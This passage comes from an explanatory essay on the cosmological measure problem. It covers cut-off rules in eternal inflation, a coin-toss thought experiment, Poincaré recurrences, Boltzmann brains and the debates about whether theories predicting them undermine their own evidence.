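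We should therefore expect to find ourselves in a much younger, hotter universe. Guth and Vanchurin cite a calculation by Tegmark that the probability of observing a microwave background colder than 3 degrees above absolute zero would be 10^(−10^56). The actual temperature is about 2.7 degrees. Observers might be scarcer in younger universes, but *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse* (2011) finds no plausible way for this to make up for a factor that large. *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) calls the proper-time rule "emphatically ruled out by observation".

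A rival rule uses scale-factor time, which advances by one unit whenever distances in the surrounding space grow by a factor of e. On this clock, all expanding regions grow at the same rate by definition, so those that inflate fastest gain no advantage. The counted region's growth time is comparable to the age of our universe, which is more than 10^17 seconds, so a one-second difference in age changes the count by only a few parts in 10^18. Both rules apply to the same universe with the same physical laws, but only the first makes our observations practically impossible.

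Scale-factor time also has problems. *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2019) points out that some regions eventually contract and that the rule gives them extra weight. The rule therefore tends to predict a negative cosmological constant (the energy of empty space), whereas the accelerating expansion of our universe suggests a positive one. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) describes a family of clocks that differ in a single number, β, with scale-factor time at β = 0. Values of β above 0 favour absurdly young universes, while values below 0 imply that most life exists in cold, empty space.

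Physicists have not settled on a rule for counting observers. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, still calls the measure problem unsolved. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) agrees, but adds that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because physicists have already discarded rules that gave absurd answers. There is a related ambiguity about whether inflation was likely to happen at all. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* compares two measures of the universe's possible states, one of which gives inflation a probability very close to 1, and the other 1 in 10^85.

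### A coin toss and two naps

A thought experiment by Guth and Vanchurin shows how a cut-off can change an ordinary probability. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two people will nap for a minute and which for an hour. Both fall asleep without knowing the result. When one of them wakes up, how likely is it that the nap was short?

The obvious answer is 1/2. Now suppose the number of such experiments triples every 59 minutes. At any cut-off, the people who have woken from short naps come from experiments that began more than a minute earlier, while those who have woken from long naps come only from experiments that began more than an hour earlier. The first group is three times as large, so the cut-off gives a short nap a probability of 3/4. If both people go back to sleep and wake again just over an hour after the toss, the probability returns to 1/2.

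*Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) explains this by treating the cut-off as a real end of time. On this view, people who wake up learn that time didn't end while they slept, which is more likely if the nap was short. Guth and Vanchurin reply that the cut-off is only a device for taking a limit. Half of the whole numbers up to N exceed N when doubled, but nobody concludes that the whole numbers end. They accept the figure of 3/4 and attribute it to a bias towards results that arrive sooner.

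They are right that the cut-off doesn't have to be an end of time, but the 3/4 is harder to accept. The coin determines when each person wakes up, and therefore when that waking enters the count, so the rule sorts the results by how the coin landed. The 3/4 seems to reflect this sorting rather than what a person who has just woken up should believe.

### Worlds that form by chance

The universe's expansion is accelerating. If a cosmological constant causes this, distant galaxies will eventually pass out of reach, and each observer's surroundings will become almost empty, though a faint warmth will always remain. In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002), Dyson, Kleban and Susskind worked out what would happen if those surroundings behaved like a sealed box that obeys ordinary quantum mechanics and whose entropy can't exceed about 10^120.

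A quantum version of Poincaré's theorem then applies. After about e^(10^120) years, the box would return by chance to something like the start of inflation and a new history would begin, and this would repeat endlessly.

The problem is that chance would produce other habitable worlds far more often. Dyson and colleagues estimated that e^(10^100) microscopic states look like our present universe, but only e^(10^10) of them could have developed from the usual start of inflation. The rest would have reached their present condition through a series of flukes. Worlds with a microwave background of 10 degrees and the same chemical elements as ours would be more common still, although the extra heat should have destroyed fragile atomic nuclei early on. The box has a finite number of states, so this comparison doesn't depend on the order in which they are counted.

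Dyson and colleagues suggested that perhaps the only reasonable conclusion is that our universe has no true cosmological constant. To keep the recurrences, *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* proposes that an expanding universe follows a different law from the one governing the box in the long run. In that model, the recurrences all resemble each other and have the same background temperature.

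### Brains without a world

An observer can arise by chance without a whole world around it. Eddington noted in 1931 that small departures from equilibrium are far more common than large ones. Most observers that arise by chance should therefore be as small and short-lived as an observer can be. Physicists call these minimal observers **Boltzmann brains**. Such a brain could have all your memories even though none of the remembered events had happened.

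Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates how many Boltzmann brains would form. A brain needs at least about 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons. Assembling them from the faint radiation of an almost empty universe would lower the entropy by about 10^66 units, so brains form at a rate of roughly e^(−10^66). He compares two universes, each the size of the region we can observe.

| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
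|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | 10^18 | e^(10^122) |
| Ordinary observers | 10^11 to 10^124 | 10^11 to 10^124 |
| Expected Boltzmann brains | practically 0 | about e^(10^122) |

The finite formula applies here too, with a tiny p and an even more extreme N. Carroll's range for the number of ordinary observers is enormous, but the comparison comes out the same anywhere in it. If the long-lived universe never ended, it would contain finitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many brains, whatever order they were counted in. In endless inflation, however, new island universes keep producing ordinary observers, so both groups are infinite and the comparison depends on the measure.

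The brains may never form. Carroll favours the view that an empty universe settles into an unchanging quantum state in which nothing really fluctuates, though he acknowledges that this depends on disputed questions about quantum mechanics. Our kind of empty space might also decay into another kind before many brains could appear. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) argues that, although the number of brains is infinite in the usual description of an endlessly expanding universe, ordinary observers far outnumber them in another description of the same universe.

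In *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026) consider a universe with finitely many energy levels whose differences are all whole-number multiples of one unit. Such a universe returns exactly to its starting state, like Simmel's first two wheels without the third. It can return long before chance would normally bring it back, which leaves relatively little time for brains to form. But the energy levels and the starting state have to be just right, and Carroll and colleagues can't yet say how the model would describe space and time.

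### A theory that undermines its own evidence

Carroll thinks the usual argument against theories that predict mostly Boltzmann brains is too hasty. The argument is that if such a theory were true, we would probably be Boltzmann brains, and we aren't. He discusses an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, in which there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live on Jupiter. If we reason as though each of us were picked at random from all the observers in the solar system, the fact that we are human makes the creatures less than 1% likely to exist, even though nobody has looked for them.

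Carroll therefore compares us only with observers who have exactly our memories and perceptions. This excludes the creatures on Jupiter, but in a long-lived universe that fluctuates at random, almost all observers with our memories would still have formed by chance. We can't rule out being one of them by checking that the world is still there a second later, since vast numbers of observers would also form by chance with false memories of having checked.

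His own argument is about what we can justifiably believe:

1. We accept a cosmological theory because of evidence from past observations.
2. According to the theory, almost everyone with our memories is a chance fluctuation whose memories are unreliable.
3. So if we believe the theory, we lose our reason for believing it.

Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, meaning that "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed." He admits that one of them could still be true, but recommends giving them a credence of nearly 0 before looking at any data.

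Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that the theories are unstable but argues that we can reject them with ordinary Bayesian reasoning, without a special principle, if we can calculate how probable our observations are under each theory. This is hard in an infinite universe, because it may require the measure that physicists lack.

### Which facts to start from

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, object to the reasoning that leads from physics to Boltzmann brains. It starts from the laws of physics and our present data, but we know the laws only because we trust records of past experiments. If we trust the records, we aren't Boltzmann brains. If we don't, we have no reason to accept the laws that the argument depends on. They compare the argument to convicting a man based on one security video while ignoring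 a second that shows someone else firing the gun.

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, make the hidden assumption precise. They treat the universe's entropy as a random process that has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time. If all we know is that entropy was low at one moment, we should expect it to be higher both before and after that moment. But the process doesn't determine at which moments we should take the entropy as known.

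- If we take only the present entropy as known, we should expect entropy to have been higher in the past, which makes our memories false. This is the Boltzmann brain hypothesis.
- If we take only the low entropy of the Big Bang as known, we should expect entropy to have risen ever since, as the second law requires.

Formally, these are the same kind of assumption applied to different dates. Wolpert and colleagues argue that we should use all the data we consider reliable, and so include both moments. For suitable values this rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, though it can also imply a small departure from the second law in the very recent past. But our evidence about the Big Bang consists of present records, and our trust in records depends on the second law, so we have to assume something at the start.

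They also criticize arguments from instability, because showing that an argument for Boltzmann brains contradicts itself doesn't show that there are none. They describe a version of the hypothesis that avoids the contradiction. If the universe fluctuated into its lowest entropy in the year 1000, everything earlier would be an illusion, but records of modern experiments would be reliable. The logical point is fair, and Carroll already concedes that an unstable theory might be true. But it does little to defend the theories he rejects. A fluctuation that includes a thousand years of real history requires much lower entropy than one that includes only a brain, so in a universe ruled by chance, almost everyone with our memories would still exist only for a moment.

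### Expecting without counting

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) abandons counting observers altogether. It argues that even in a universe without Boltzmann brains, people who didn't favour some hypotheses over others from the start would have to conclude that they were probably such brains. It also argues that people who gave more weight to simpler hypotheses would make ordinary predictions even in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. If so, the number of brains is no reason to reject a cosmological theory.

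McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a more radical version. Müller holds that you aren't located at any one of the places where your present state of mind occurs. In his view, your next experience is a matter of chance, and continuations are more likely if a short computer program could produce them from your present state. An ordinary next minute is simpler in this sense than a sudden collapse into radiation, so it is more likely however many Boltzmann brains there are. McQueen objects that a full description of a Boltzmann brain's state might include the effects of its surroundings on its outer layers, in which case collapse could be the simpler continuation.

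Both versions replace counting with an assumption about simplicity that no observation of how many brains exist could test. Yet people already rely on a similar assumption when they expect the future to resemble the past. It seems more reasonable to admit relying on such an assumption than to look for a frequency that an infinite universe may not have.

An infinite universe can make it almost certain that ordinary people and Boltzmann brains both exist somewhere. For a coin toss, we can still rely on the probability of 1/2 and ignore how many copies of us get each result. But the laws of physics don't give a probability of being one observer instead of another. In a finite universe, we could use the share of observers of each kind as a guide, but when there are infinitely many of both, that share depends on the order in which we count them.
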